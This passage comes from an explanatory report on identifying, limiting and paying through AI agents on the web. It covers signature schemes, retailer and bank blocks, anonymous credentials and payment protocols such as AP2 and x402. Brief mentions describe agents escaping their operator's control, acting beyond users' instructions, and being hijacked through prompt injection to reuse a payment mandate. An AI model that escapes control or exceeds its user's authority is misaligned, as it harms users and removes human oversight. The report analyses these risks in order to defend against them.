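The first three rows come from Rijo's explainer on Web Bot Auth. Google advises sites to keep checking addresses and to treat signatures as a supplement. The rows on Dots and Instinct come from *Silent Agents Are Already on Your Site* by Maynard, whose employer, Akamai, sells tools for managing bots.

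Maynard describes Muse as an agent that does not sign its requests, but *Meta's Muse agent gains a signed ID in a quiet test* (Rijo, 2026) reports that DataDome found Meta had quietly begun to sign some of them. Both accounts can be roughly right, because very few of the requests were signed. There appears to be no public figure for the share of all agents' requests that are signed.

Dots shows how signing requests can put an agent at a disadvantage. OpenAI tells customers that if a website blocks the agent's cloud browser, they can ask the agent to try again from their own computer. The site can easily block the signed requests, but the agent can then return without a signature. Amazon and several banks have blocked some agents altogether. If signing mainly makes agents easier to block, their makers have little reason to do it. They would have more reason if sites gave signed agents benefits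 such as a higher rate limit or access to pages closed to unknown bots.

### Where identification would help most

Signatures should help most with faulty agents whose operators are honest. In the earlier example, 50 agents kept a server overloaded by each retrying ten times a second. If one company ran all 50 and signed their requests, the server could limit the company to 20 requests a second, whatever addresses it used. The site's operator would also know which domain was responsible, and the company could fix every copy of the agent with a single correction.

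The same limit would also slow any well-behaved agents the company runs. If it had 500 of those, they would have to share the 20 requests a second with the 50 faulty ones. An identifier for each copy or each customer would let the server limit only the faulty agents.

Identification does less to stop deliberate attacks, because a malicious operator can leave out the signature or use a new domain. It would also do little to stop many agents in a market from reacting the same way, because brokers already know who their customers are. It may help trace agents that escape their operator's control, if they send their requests through the operator's usual system and that system signs them automatically. Their requests may go unsigned if they find another route, as agents did in the Hugging Face break-in.

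Apparently no one has published a test of whether signing reduces overloads, fraud or other harm by AI agents. Cloudflare would be well placed to run one. It could ask customers to volunteer, choose half of them at random, and require signatures on their sites from any client that exceeds a set number of requests. Comparing these sites with the rest would show the rule's effects, including whether agents respond by spreading their requests across more addresses.

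## What do identification rules cost in openness and privacy?

Identification rules can shut out harmless people and software, give a few companies control over which agents may use the web, and let sites link records of one person's activity. These drawbacks are easier to justify when an agent moves money or publishes code than when it only reads public pages. In autumn 2026, Amazon and several large US banks went beyond asking agents to identify themselves and blocked some of them entirely.

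### Amazon's block on Muse

Meta released Muse, a personal assistant that can shop, send emails and fill in forms, on 8 September 2026. Amazon asked Meta to keep Muse off its store, and Meta declined. An Amazon spokesperson confirmed that the company began blocking Muse on the night of 20 September (*Amazon blocks Meta's Muse AI agent from its retail site*, The Business Times, 2026). The spokesperson said that apps that buy things for customers should operate openly and respect a business's decision about whether to take part.

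Amazon also objected that Muse did not identify itself and appeared to store customers' passwords. Meta said in its launch statement, quoted in Engadget's *Amazon bars Meta's Muse AI from shopping on its site*, that passwords go into secure storage, where Muse can use them without seeing them. Both accounts can be true. This storage makes it harder for the language model to leak a password, but it doesn't stop the agent from misusing the account. Meta also says that Muse asks for confirmation before sensitive actions and that a second agent checks what it sends, according to Digital Trends' *Amazon just kicked Meta’s AI shopper out of the digital mall*. Amazon has no obvious way to verify either safeguard.

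Amazon also has a commercial reason to object. It builds its own shopping agents, and an outside agent could send customers to other shops, costing Amazon sales and advertising revenue. Its spokesperson said it is standard practice for apps to get a business's agreement first. Yet Amazon's own tool for buying from other companies' sites lets brands opt out, which is a weaker condition than getting their agreement first.

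The law does not clearly favour either side. Amazon had earlier sued the AI company Perplexity over the shopping agent in its Comet browser. On 4 August 2026, a federal appeals court threw out a preliminary order against Perplexity. It found that, under the anti-hacking law, the person using Comet, not Perplexity, was accessing Amazon's computers. National Law Review's *When an AI Agent Visits a Website* explains that this finding depended on Comet running on the user's own computer. Muse runs in Meta's cloud, as Maynard notes, so the same reasoning may not protect Meta. Retailers can still sue over breaches of their terms, according to Mondaq's *Who's Really At The Keyboard?* (2026). The ruling may also lead developers to move agents onto customers' own computers, where sites find them hardest to identify.

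### The banks' limits

In mid-October, executives or spokespeople at several US financial firms described limits on outside AI agents. The table draws mainly on National Law Review's *Major Banks Move to Block or Limit Customer-Directed AI Agents*. The Bank of America row comes from IBTimes UK's *US Banks Block AI Agents From Customer Accounts* and PYMNTS's *Big Banks Won't Let Outside AI Agents Move Money*.

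| Firm | Position on outside agents | What customers can still do |
|---|---|---|
| JPMorgan Chase | May not log in with a customer's password | Share account data through approved connections |
| Citigroup | May not log in or make transactions | Share limited data through certain providers |
| Charles Schwab | Blocks unauthorised agents | Wait for a read-only connection, now in development |
| Bank of America | A person must authorise money leaving an account | Let approved services read balances |
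| Wells Fargo | No outright block | Use an agent at their own risk, under terms effective 24 November |

The limits look mostly precautionary, because there is little public evidence that agents had done much damage before they were imposed. Axios reported that some agents appeared to act beyond their users' instructions, but neither Axios nor Reuters confirmed that any customer had lost money, according to Gulf News' *Major US banks block AI agents from accessing customer accounts*. Morgan Stanley also blocked outside agents, although it said it had not seen any rogue ones on its platforms. Schwab's chief executive put its blocks at "tens and twenties" a week, according to IBTimes UK's *Unauthorized AI Agents Are Already Inside Bank Accounts*.

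The banks still have a real security problem, because an agent that logs in with a customer's password looks like the customer and has the same permissions. It is also unclear who should pay for an agent's mistake. Bank of America tells customers who share a login with an agent that "you're responsible for activity resulting from that access", quoted in Search Engine Journal's *Businesses Treat Your AI Agent 3 Different Ways* (2026). Yet in a SEON poll of 2,026 US adults, 65% said they would hold the company behind the agent responsible for fraud, according to Biometric Update. SEON is a fraud-prevention firm.

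Banks also profit when customers leave money in accounts that pay almost no interest. A balance of $5,000 earns $5 a year at 0.1%, a typical rate for a checking account, but $165 at 3.3%. An agent could move the money automatically, and one estimate cited by National Law Review puts the potential cost to banks at $47 billion a year. Banks could also defend a ban on outside agents on grounds of stability, because if many agents moved savings on the same day, a bank could lose funding faster than it could replace it, much as in the simulated fund run. Limiting how fast money can leave would address that risk more directly than a ban.

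### Access: who gets refused

A rule that every agent must identify itself is easy for large companies to follow. A small developer may find it much harder, especially if each site has its own requirements. Suppose 200 shops each require a different connection that takes two days to build. One developer would need 400 working days to build them all, while a company with 100 engineers could finish in four days.

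Approved lists can exclude small operators even where the technical standard is open to all. To join Cloudflare's list, an operator must apply, meet Cloudflare's policies and send enough traffic, according to Agent Community, a website about AI agents. Cloudflare removes operators whose traffic stops and restores them when it resumes. A researcher who collects web pages once a year could struggle to stay on such a list, and an agent someone wrote for private use might never qualify.

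Some researchers also need to avoid being recognised. Someone testing whether a shop varies its prices by customer has to look like an ordinary customer, because a shop that recognised the test could change the prices it showed.

Identifying themselves often makes archives easier to block. In August 2025 Reddit said it would block the Internet Archive, which preserves copies of web pages, from most of its site because AI companies had been taking Reddit's content from the archived copies. The Archive's crawler was easy to block because it identified itself.

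Flanagan points out that some people use agents because a disability makes websites hard to navigate. If a site refuses their agent, they may not be able to use the site at all.

Sites also make mistakes when they try to detect agents that don't sign. Suppose a shop has 99,000 human visitors and 1,000 unsigned agents a day, and its detector catches 90% of the agents but wrongly flags 1% of the people. It would refuse 900 agents and 990 people. People who use unusual browsers or assistive software would probably be over-represented among those 990. Maynard, whose employer sells such detectors, reports that retailers get complaints about agents that couldn't complete a purchase, usually because bot protection flagged them rather than because the retailer chose to block them.

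### Concentration: who decides which agents count

Cloudflare helps write the signing standard, keeps a widely used list of approved agents and sells tools that sites use to block the rest. It advises most sites to allow the agents it has verified. Sites can choose differently, but many small ones will probably keep the recommended setting, which would put unlisted agents at a disadvantage across the web.

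Cloudflare's *Building an open Agentic Internet* answers that anyone can implement the standards, and that the company is "one option, not the whole stack". This is a good answer to the worry that one company might own the protocol, but it is less convincing about the list that sites consult, because an operator left off that list cannot make thousands of sites use another.

A shared list can also spread errors. If 10,000 sites use the same list and it drops an operator by mistake, that operator's agents lose access to all 10,000 sites at once. Agents that were halfway through a task might then all retry or switch to other sites at the same time. A site could reduce this risk by checking more than one list, or by giving dropped agents a lower rate limit before blocking them.

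Separate lists and protocols would also create problems. South, Nagabhushanaradhya and colleagues (2025) warn that if each vendor develops its own identity system for agents, developers will have to build a separate connection to each one, and each system's security model will have its own weaknesses.

### Privacy: what a signed trail reveals

The basic signatures that agents use today identify only the operator, so they reveal little about the people using the agents. More useful forms of identification reduce privacy further. If each customer has a separate key, sites can recognise that customer wherever the agent goes.

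Suppose Alice's agent visits a pharmacy, a job board and an airline and gives all three the same identifier. If the companies or a data broker combine their records, they may work out that she has a medical condition and is flying to an interview. An agent's requests can also reveal more than ordinary browsing. Flanagan contrasts visiting several airlines' websites with asking an agent for a flight that suits a medical condition, stays under a certain price and arrives in time for an interview that the person's employer doesn't know about.

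Replacing a person's name with a code may not protect their privacy. If the code is a standard hash of Alice's email address, anyone with a list of addresses can hash each one and look for a match. Using a different code for each site would make matching much harder.

A central service that checks agents also creates a record of what people do through them. If an airline has to ask the service about an agent before each booking, the company running the service can see all of the user's bookings, according to Biometric Update's *Indicio*. The article reports on a webinar by Indicio, which sells an alternative in which people carry their own digital credentials.

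### How anonymous credentials work

An anonymous credential proves a fact about its holder, such as that they are within a rate limit, without revealing who they are. The simplest kind works like a book of numbered tickets. A company, the issuer, checks that Alice has an account and signs up to 100 tickets a day for her. Her agent gives a website one ticket with each request. The site checks the issuer's signature, records the ticket's number and rejects any number it has seen before.

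If the issuer could see the numbers while signing them, it could later help the site trace each ticket to Alice. A blind signature, which the cryptographer David Chaum proposed in the early 1980s, prevents this. This example uses small numbers, and every calculation keeps only the remainder after dividing by 33. The issuer makes signatures with a secret number, 7, and publishes another number, 3, for checking them.

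1. The agent picks 5 as its ticket number and 2 as a random disguise. It calculates 5 × 2³ = 40, which leaves a remainder of 7, and sends the issuer that 7.
2. The issuer raises 7 to its secret power, also 7, gets a remainder of 28 and returns it.
3. The agent divides 28 by its disguise, 2. The result, 14, is a valid signature on ticket 5.
4. The site checks it by calculating 14³ = 2,744, which leaves a remainder of 5, the ticket's number.

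In general, the issuer receives m × rᵉ, where m is the ticket number, r the disguise and e the public power. Raising this to the secret power d gives mᵈ × r, because e and d cancel out on r. Dividing by r leaves the signature, mᵈ.

The issuer has seen only 7 and 28, so it can't tell which ticket it signed. Ticket 2 with a disguise of 26 would also have produced 7, and every other valid ticket number has a disguise that would do the same. Real systems use numbers with hundreds of digits and add a step that prevents forgery. In 2024, the IETF published standards for Privacy Pass, which can use such signatures.

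Newer designs replace the book of tickets with a single credential. For each request, the agent computes a random-looking code from a secret in the credential, the site's name, the date and a counter from 1 to 100. It sends the code with a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that the credential is valid and the counter is in range without revealing either. A 101st request to the same site that day would have to reuse a counter, which would produce a code the site had already received. Two sites can't match an agent's codes, because each code depends on the site's name. But the agent can make 100 requests a day at every site, so the limit does not cap its total activity.

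### What anonymity gives up

An anonymous limit caps the speed of abuse but not its duration. Suppose someone uses all 100 daily requests to guess other people's passwords. A site that could recognise the abuser might block them after the first day and 100 guesses. If the site can only check that each request is within the limit, the abuser can return every day and make 3,000 guesses in a month. The site also can't build trust in a well-behaved agent or find out afterwards whose agent caused an accident.

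Leaving the date and counter out of the code would restore some accountability. The agent would then show the same code on every visit to one site but different codes at other sites. The site could block a repeat abuser or reward good behaviour but still could not match its records with another site's.

To stop one person from collecting thousands of anonymous credentials, the issuer would have to check each applicant's account, device or identity, which moves part of the privacy problem to the issuer. Control can also become concentrated in a few companies again, because sites will accept credentials only from issuers they trust. And if an agent logs in to its user's account, the site knows whose agent it is even if the credential is anonymous.

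### Trusted Agent Delegation

Cloudflare's *Agents aren’t humans (but they kinda are)* (2026) introduced Trusted Agent Delegation in November, in partnership with Tools for Humanity. According to Biometric Update, the framework offers sites four levels of identification.

| Level | What the site can recognise | What it can act on |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Only the agent | Everyone who uses the agent |
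| Session | One running copy of the agent | That session |
| Account | The same user on later visits | That user's account with the agent |
| Unique | The same person everywhere | That person, even with a new account or agent |

A site could choose a higher level for riskier actions. At the account level, the agent's operator or a third party supplies the identifier. The unique level uses a government ID or proof that the holder is a particular human.

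Cloudflare explains the need for these levels with the example of Ezra, a human assistant who runs errands for four clients. If a store and a client dispute a purchase, the store can't prove who ordered it, because it dealt only with Ezra. If a bank notices that one client is using Ezra to guess passwords, it can only ban Ezra, which also locks out the other three clients.

Suppose an agent has 10,000 customers and 20 of them use it to guess passwords on a site. If the site blocks the agent, 9,980 people who did nothing wrong lose access. With account identifiers, the site can block only the 20, although they may return if the operator lets them open new accounts. The framework therefore requires operators to act against users whom sites report, as email providers do with spammers. Cloudflare plans to ask for evidence of such controls before it verifies an agent. A large operator can hire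 staff to handle reports, but a lone developer may struggle to keep up, so this requirement could make access harder for small operators.

Both companies could profit if sites adopted the framework. Tools for Humanity makes World ID, a proof-of-human credential that fits the framework's "unique" level. The company says World ID has more than 40 million users. Nearly 20 million of them verified themselves in person, which usually means an iris scan. Cloudflare sells bot controls and would help decide which operators had done enough. Both companies therefore have a reason to favour more identification than a site may need, though this doesn't make the proposal wrong.

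Biometric Update warned that identifiers that follow people across services could harm their privacy. This concern applies most strongly to the unique level. World ID has faced similar objections, and in 2024 data protection authorities in Spain and Hong Kong ordered it to stop scanning irises. Rijo noted that the coalition behind the framework had not named its members, which makes it hard to judge whether small developers, privacy groups or disabled users have any say. The framework also depends on operators at its middle levels being honest, because they could give an abusive customer a new identifier after each complaint.

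### Security or protection from competition?

Companies that block outside agents often have both good security reasons and commercial reasons. One way to judge how much security explains a block is to check whether an outside agent can get in by meeting the same conditions as the company's own. JPMorgan is building Smart Cash, a tool to move customers' idle money, according to PYMNTS. If the bank let Smart Cash do this but refused an outside agent with equally strict limits and equally clear liability, security would explain less of the refusal.

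The appeals court in the Perplexity case also gave weight to competition, finding that barring the agent "would impair consumer choice and needlessly limit development of a nascent technology", as quoted in MediaPost's *Appeals Court Sides Against Amazon, Lifts Perplexity Ban* (2026). An agent that compares every shop's prices is useful partly because no shop controls it.

Open-banking rules offer one way to balance the two concerns. In October 2024 the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau issued a rule requiring banks to share a customer's data, without charge, with third parties the customer had authorised. Banking groups sued, a court blocked enforcement, and the bureau is now reconsidering the rule, including whether banks may charge fees and who may act for a customer. The rule mainly covers data, so it would not on its own give agents a general right to move money.

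The European Union combines identification with a right of access, while the US banks' customers have no comparable guarantee for their agents. Since 2018, the EU's payment services directive, PSD2, has let customers use a licensed company to read their payment accounts or start payments. The company must identify itself to the bank, but the bank cannot demand a contract with it. An AI developer would need a licence or a licensed partner, which is expensive for a small firm.

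In the speech on AI and financial stability quoted earlier, Breeden warned of fragmentation and walled gardens as AI firms and payment systems each develop their own protocols for agents. A walled garden is a service that works only with products its owner approves. It may be safer for its users, but if each bank, shop and AI company builds one, customers will have to choose an agent based on which businesses accept it.

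In October, Walmart announced separate profiles for agents within a customer's account. The customer either approves each purchase or sets a spending limit, such as $50, and Walmart can tell the agent's purchases from the customer's. This solves password sharing without banning agents, but each shop that copies it could require its own integration.

There may still be time to agree on common rules. The delivery company DoorDash said outside agents had placed "maybe several hundred orders in total", compared with 993 million total orders in a single quarter, according to Search Engine Journal.

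### Which actions justify identification

The case for identification rules is strongest when agents move money. A mistaken payment can be hard to recover, and the bank needs to know whether the customer authorised it. The bank already knows the customer, so identifying the agent reveals relatively little new information. The main objection is that a bank could use the requirement to keep out competitors, or people who depend on an agent because of a disability. Both problems are smaller if the bank admits any agent that proves its authority and accepts the same limits. The agent doesn't need to reveal the customer's identity to every other company involved.

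Publishing code also justifies some identification, because one bad package can reach thousands of systems before anyone notices. The operators of a software package catalogue need to be able to find a publisher's other packages and stop that publisher from adding more, but they do not always need a legal name. Volunteers write much of the software that others share and reuse, some of them under pseudonyms, and a real-name rule could drive them away. A lasting pseudonym with a protected signing key would let operators link a publisher's packages, although an attacker could start again under a new pseudonym.

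The case for requiring identification to read public pages is weak. A single reading rarely causes harm that anyone needs to reverse, and identification would reveal a great deal because the site usually has no other way to know who the reader is. Infosecurity Magazine also treats research and price comparison as low-stakes tasks that agents can do without a person's approval, unlike committing funds. Maynard recommends leaving browsing open while the industry works out how agents should identify themselves, and checking logins and transactions more closely.

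The best argument for requiring identification is that automated readers cost sites money. They can overload a site, as Wikipedia's operators found, and a site that sells advertising earns nothing when an agent reads the page. But a site can reduce overload with rate limits, and it can ask only the heaviest users for a signature or an anonymous token. The loss of advertising raises a dispute about who should pay for the web, and making every reader identify themselves would sacrifice too much openness and privacy to settle it.

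## How can payments made by agents be capped, delayed or reversed?

A cap on an agent's spending works best when a system outside the agent checks it as the agent commits to pay. Delaying the payment gives someone time to catch a mistake the check missed. Whether the customer can get the money back depends mostly on how the agent paid. Cardholders can often dispute a payment weeks later, but a cryptocurrency transfer is usually final within seconds or minutes.

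### From instruction to settlement

Suppose Alice asks her agent to buy a coffee grinder if the price falls to $200. The agent finds one for $199 while she is asleep. A limit can apply to the payment at five points.

| Point | Example limit | A mistake it could miss |
|---|---|---|
| Mandate, the signed record of what Alice allowed | One grinder from three named shops, up to $200, by Friday | A poor grinder at $199 |
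| Wallet, which holds her payment details | $500 a week for all her agents | A bad purchase within the budget |
| Merchant | Two grinders per customer | The same order at another shop |
| Card network | A card number that works only for this agent | A wrong order by the right agent |
| Bank | Her balance, a daily limit, a hold on unusual payments | A small payment that looks normal |

The mandate is the only one of the five that records what Alice wanted to buy.

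In a card purchase, the buyer's bank approves the payment within seconds, but the merchant usually receives the money a day or more later. During that delay, a merchant that hasn't yet shipped the goods can cancel the purchase at little cost. Instant bank transfers don't have this delay.

### How a mandate works in AP2

Google announced AP2, the Agent Payments Protocol, in September 2025. Work on it continues at the FIDO Alliance, an industry body that develops authentication standards. AP2's specification, *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, covers purchases the user approves directly and those the agent makes alone. Alice's overnight purchase would take five steps.

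1. The agent drafts her conditions. A "trusted surface", a screen that runs on ordinary code instead of a language model, shows them to her.
2. Alice approves them, perhaps with a fingerprint, and the trusted surface signs two "open" mandates. The checkout mandate covers what the agent may buy, and the payment mandate covers how much it may pay and from which account.
3. When the price falls, the shop signs the contents of the basket. The agent signs two "closed" mandates tied to that exact basket.
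4. The wallet checks the payment mandates before it releases a payment token, and the shop checks the checkout mandates. The payment processor checks that the token belongs to this basket.
5. The shop and the processor return signed receipts.

A failed check stops the purchase. If a shop can't tell whether the basket meets one of Alice's conditions, it must refuse the mandate, and the agent can then ask her to approve the basket herself.

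These checks don't depend on the agent being trustworthy. *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* assumes that developers can't prevent prompt injection (hidden instructions in text that an agent reads), so it treats every agent as a potential attacker.

A payment mandate can limit the size of each payment, the total spent, the frequency, the payees and the dates. Suppose Alice allows one coffee order a month for 12 months, up to $100 each time, with a total budget of $1,000. If every order costs $100, the eleventh fails because the budget has run out. The total limit works only if whoever checks the mandate keeps a running total.

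A hijacked agent could use a mandate for a single purchase to authorize payment for a grinder at two shops in the same second, and each shop would see a valid mandate. AP2 forbids this but relies on the agent's own software to follow the rule. The wallet would receive both payment mandates, and the specification allows but does not require it to reject the second. Wallets could prevent the second payment by always rejecting that mandate.

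### Visa, Mastercard and x402

Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol helps a shop recognise agents that Visa has approved. The agent signs its request much as it would under Web Bot Auth. The shop then checks the signature against Visa's registry, according to VentureBeat. The request can also carry payment information, the agent's intent and details that help the shop recognise the customer, Electronic Payments International reports. Visa limited the first specifications to its own network. Its developer guide, *Getting started with Trusted Agent Protocol*, presents the protocol as a way to tell legitimate agents from malicious bots, but an approved agent can still buy the wrong item.

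Mastercard Agent Pay gives an agent a token that stands in for the customer's card number. The agent is still making a card payment, so the card's limits and dispute process apply. Mastercard is also adding Web Bot Auth signatures, according to Digital Transactions.

Banks can also learn that an agent was involved in a payment. PayPal says AP2's payment mandate can be sent with the card authorisation and show whether a person was present, "without altering network flows". A bank could use that information to hold riskier payments, but the mandate doesn't itself delay payments.

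x402, which the cryptocurrency company Coinbase started, lets an agent pay for a web request directly. The server replies with the HTTP code 402, "Payment Required", and a price. The agent's wallet signs a transfer, and the agent repeats the request. In the common version, which uses a digital token worth one dollar, the signature covers the recipient, the amount and a short period in which the transfer is valid.

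A cap on each payment offers little protection because agents can make many tiny payments. Suppose a faulty agent requests a one-cent data feed ten times a second. It spends $360 an hour without exceeding a limit of $1 per payment. If its wallet holds only $50, it stops after just over eight minutes.

| Design | Who signs what | Available caps | Who bears a wrong payment | Can anyone undo it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
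| AP2 | The user or agent signs mandates, and the shop signs the basket | Item, shop, amount, total, frequency, dates | AP2 provides evidence but doesn't decide | Depends on the payment method |
| Visa Trusted Agent Protocol | The agent signs its request to the shop | Limits on the card | Card dispute rules and the law decide | Often, through a card dispute |
| Mastercard Agent Pay | The agent signs its request and pays with a token | Limits on the card or token | Card dispute rules and the law decide | Often, through a card dispute |
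| x402 | The agent's wallet signs the transfer | Size of each payment, wallet balance | Usually the wallet's owner | Only if the recipient returns the money |

### A limit lowered during a negotiation

Reid and colleagues give an example of a cap that fails because the agent relies on an old copy of the limit. A company authorises its agent to spend up to $20,000 on server hardware, and the agent negotiates with a seller's agent for several days. A manager then realises the limit should have been $10,000 and corrects it in the company's access system. The days and final price below are invented.

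| Time | Event | Limit the agent uses | Actual limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monday, 9 a.m. | The agent checks its authority and begins | $20,000 | $20,000 |
| Tuesday, 2 p.m. | The manager lowers the limit | $20,000 | $10,000 |
| Wednesday, 11 a.m. | The agent agrees to pay $16,000 | $20,000 | $10,000 |

The company has committed to pay $6,000 more than it meant to allow, and its practical remedy is to file a dispute with the marketplace. By then the seller may have shipped the hardware or hired subcontractors.

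A signed mandate would not have helped if it was still valid on Wednesday, because the seller would have accepted a $16,000 order under the signed limit of $20,000. AP2 recommends that mandates expire as soon as the task allows, and its sample mandates last one hour. If the mandate had expired that quickly, the agent would have needed a new one on Wednesday, and the manager would have approved one for $10,000. AP2 relies mainly on the agent's software for cancelling a mandate early, and this software should let users manage the mandates they have signed.

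If the agent had checked the limit again just before committing, the access system would have returned $10,000 and the deal would have failed. That system should also reserve the money when it approves a deal, so that two agents can't each spend $8,000 of the same $10,000.

A clearance period is a wait between agreement and final commitment. With a 24-hour period, the company could cancel until 11 a.m. on Thursday. The manager might notice the $16,000 price in a notification, or the access system could compare it with the current limit before releasing the payment. The company could still cancel if the manager discovered the mistake on Wednesday afternoon, when a check at commitment would already have passed. The seller also has to wait before shipping the hardware, because shipping it on Wednesday would defeat the purpose of the delay.

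Reid and colleagues also suggest having both agents confirm the terms in a fixed format before committing. That could catch a different error, such as one agent treating $16,000 as the total and the other as the price per server.

Some cryptocurrency wallets keep the spending limit in a smart contract, a program that runs on a blockchain. The contract checks the current limit at every payment, so the agent can't rely on an old copy. Changing the limit requires a blockchain transaction, which takes time and carries a fee.

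### Gaps common to all the designs

*SoK* (Mao, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the security of agents that trade and pay, compared seven payment and commerce protocols and one protocol that connects agents to tools. None of the eight covered all five areas examined: the agent's reasoning, payment authorisation, trust between agents, market manipulation and regulatory compliance. The comparison relies largely on specifications and earlier research, and describes the protocols as of early 2026.

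Payment protocols are better at protecting an agent's good decisions from tampering than at preventing bad ones. Suppose Alice's agent is buying a grinder and has chosen the right shop, but a malicious tool then changes the recipient of the payment. A mandate restricted to named shops will block the payment. If the tool instead gives the agent false reviews and the agent chooses a poor grinder, the protocol won't stop the purchase, because every signature is valid.

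Escrow can help when payments would otherwise be final. A third party holds the money until the buyer receives what they paid for. A proposed Ethereum standard, ERC-8183, lets an "evaluator" decide whether a seller has done the work. Its designers pointed to more than $3 million in transactions between agents on one platform that had no escrow or verification, though nobody has audited that figure. Mao and colleagues warn that a seller could bribe the evaluator or secretly run it.

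### Who pays for a mistake?

Responsibility is hard to assign because an agent's action may depend on a model, a tool and a wallet from different companies. *Agent-to-Agent Finance* (Gong, 2026) argues that a person or institution must remain accountable and that each important step should stay within their mandate. Mao and colleagues add that when responsibility is spread so widely, no single company has enough reason to pay for security.

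US rules on electronic transfers protect consumers against unauthorised payments. They generally don't cover payments by someone the consumer gave access to, unless the consumer has already told the bank that this person no longer has permission. It is unclear how this exception applies to software, so someone who gives an agent their bank password may have weaker protection than someone whose password was stolen.

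In the UK, banks must normally refund payments that customers did not authorise. Since October 2024 they must also reimburse many people tricked into sending a bank transfer, up to £85,000, with the sending and receiving firms sharing the cost. Neither rule clearly covers an agent's mistaken purchase when no fraud is involved. The Treasury's National Payments Vision, published in November 2024, included a plan to move the detailed rules on customer authentication into the FCA's rulebook. The FCA could then adapt those rules to agents without new legislation.

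Researchers at Microsoft, Google DeepMind, Columbia University and two start-ups have also proposed the Agentic Risk Standard, which includes private insurance (Lichtenberg, 2026, *What do you do when your AI agent hallucinates with your money?*). For a task such as writing a report, escrow would hold the agent's fee until it delivered. For a task that puts the customer's money at risk, such as currency trading, the agent's provider would post collateral. An underwriter could also charge a premium and repay the customer if the agent failed.

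The standard's designers acknowledge that pricing the risk will be the main obstacle. Suppose each job handles $10,000 of a customer's money and one job in 1,000 loses all of it, so the expected loss is $10 a job. If failures are independent, an underwriter that covers 10,000 jobs a day should expect about ten claims a day, worth $100,000. If a bad update to a shared model makes every agent fail on the same day, the underwriter owes $100 million.

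### What limits on bank transfers have achieved

Several countries have added caps and delays to instant payments between people, mostly to fight fraud and robbery. In October 2021 Brazil limited night-time transfers between individuals on Pix, its instant payment system, to 1,000 reais, then less than $200, because criminals had been briefly kidnapping people and forcing them to send money. Customers could lower their limit immediately but had to wait at least 24 hours to raise it. The same rule would suit agents, because it would stop a hijacked agent or a hasty user from immediately removing a cap.

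A month later Brazil introduced a recovery scheme. When a victim reports a fraud, the receiving bank freezes whatever remains in the account. The scheme originally covered only the first account to receive the money, so fraudsters could defeat it by quickly moving the money on. A new version that traces the money through further accounts became compulsory in early 2026.

Losses from Pix fraud continued to grow after both measures. According to the central bank, they rose 70%, from about 2.9 billion reais in 2023 to 4.9 billion in 2024. The total value of Pix payments rose 54% over the same period, so losses relative to payment value rose by only about a tenth. These totals are weak evidence about the effect of the night-time limit, which was aimed at robbery and was in force throughout both years.

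Since 30 October 2024, UK banks have been able to delay a suspicious payment until the end of the fourth business day after the customer orders it. Previously they had to complete or refuse the payment by the end of the next business day. The table uses figures from UK Finance, the banks' trade body, on scams that trick people into sending money.

| Period | Cases | Losses |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 232,000 | £460 million |
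| 2024 | 186,000 | £451 million |
| First half of 2025, against a year earlier | Down 8% | Up 12% |

We can't tell from these figures what the delays achieved. The new power applied to only the last two months of 2024, and the number of cases was already falling before it could have had much effect. The rule on reimbursement also took effect in the same month as the power, which gave banks another reason to block scams.

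In 2022, after fraudsters took S$13.7 million from about 790 customers of one bank, Singapore's banks began making customers wait at least 12 hours before using a new phone to approve payments. Reported losses from all scams rose from S$632 million in 2021 to S$661 million in 2022, but in many of those scams the victims sent the money themselves, so the delay would not have affected those losses.

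Delays might work better against agents' mistakes than against scams. A scam victim often still believes the scammer's story when the bank calls, but a customer who sees an order for 400 bags of coffee instead of 4 will immediately recognise the error. However, UK banks could not use their new power to delay payments for the coffee order, because it requires reasonable grounds to suspect fraud or dishonesty by someone other than the customer.

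### Many withdrawals at once

Caps on single payments do almost nothing to stop many agents from moving deposits at the same time. Suppose 200,000 customers of one bank have agents that watch interest rates, and one morning each agent moves $5,000 to a rival. The bank loses $1 billion in deposits, although no payment exceeds a cap of $10,000 and every customer authorised the transfer. Mao and colleagues make the same point about markets.

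People can already cause such a run without agents. On 9 March 2023, customers tried to withdraw $42 billion from Silicon Valley Bank, about a quarter of its deposits, and requests for roughly $100 billion more were waiting for the next day. Agents could request withdrawals even faster, including at night.

A daily cap for each customer would help more. With a cap of $1,000, the 200,000 agents could withdraw only $200 million a day, so the bank would have five days to raise money. But the cap would block many rent payments. Agents that knew about it might start withdrawing at the first sign of trouble, much as traders may sell early when they expect a halt. Since October 2025, Singapore's major banks have held or rejected online transfers that would take more than half of a large account's balance within a day. That rule protects individual customers from having their accounts emptied, but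 200,000 smaller withdrawals could still go through.

A bank or payment system would have to monitor total withdrawals to address the combined effect. Reid and colleagues suggest compulsory delays between an agent's decision and its market action, along with automatic limits that tighten as more agents act together. A bank could apply this idea by spreading out, over several days, transfers made only to earn better interest. At the interest rates mentioned earlier, moving $5,000 earns only about 44 cents more a day, so these customers would lose little by waiting. The same delay would be much more harmful if the bank were failing and some deposits were uninsured.

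### What the protections cost

Fraud checks delay many legitimate payments for each bad one they catch, because bad payments are rare. Suppose 100 of every million payments are fraudulent or mistaken, and a bank's system holds 80 of them along with 0.5% of the rest. The system would then hold about 5,000 legitimate payments, more than 60 for each bad one. A day's delay hardly matters when buying a coffee grinder, but it could make someone miss a rent deadline or lose a flight booking.

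Clearance periods and escrow also tie up money. A merchant that sells $10,000 of goods a day and waits three days longer for payment has an extra $30,000 outstanding at any time. Borrowing that amount at 8% would cost it $2,400 a year, or about 0.07% of sales. A small business that can't borrow may have to buy less stock.

Requests for approval take up the user's attention. If an agent negotiates for three days with mandates that expire every hour, it may have to ask for approval 72 times, and its user will probably stop reading the requests. Longer mandates with a fresh check before the agent commits would require fewer approvals. A company could also let small orders from its usual suppliers go through at once, and reserve the clearance period and the manager's approval for a $16,000 order from a new supplier.

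## How can harmful code and tools be kept from spreading between agents?

Registries can limit the spread of harmful code by checking who publishes each release and by withdrawing bad releases quickly. Users can also wait a day or more before installing a new version, and this rule has the best evidence. Withdrawing a key or tool that other systems already trust is harder, as the history of web certificates shows.

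### Why registries spread faults

The npm registry holds JavaScript packages, and PyPI holds Python packages. Most packages depend on others, which the installer downloads automatically, often in the newest version. Suppose a travel-booking agent uses a calendar package, which in turn uses a time-zone package. A bad release of the time-zone package can reach the agent within hours, even though the agent's operator may never have heard of the package's maintainer. The same release can reach thousands of other systems whose operators have no dealings with each other.

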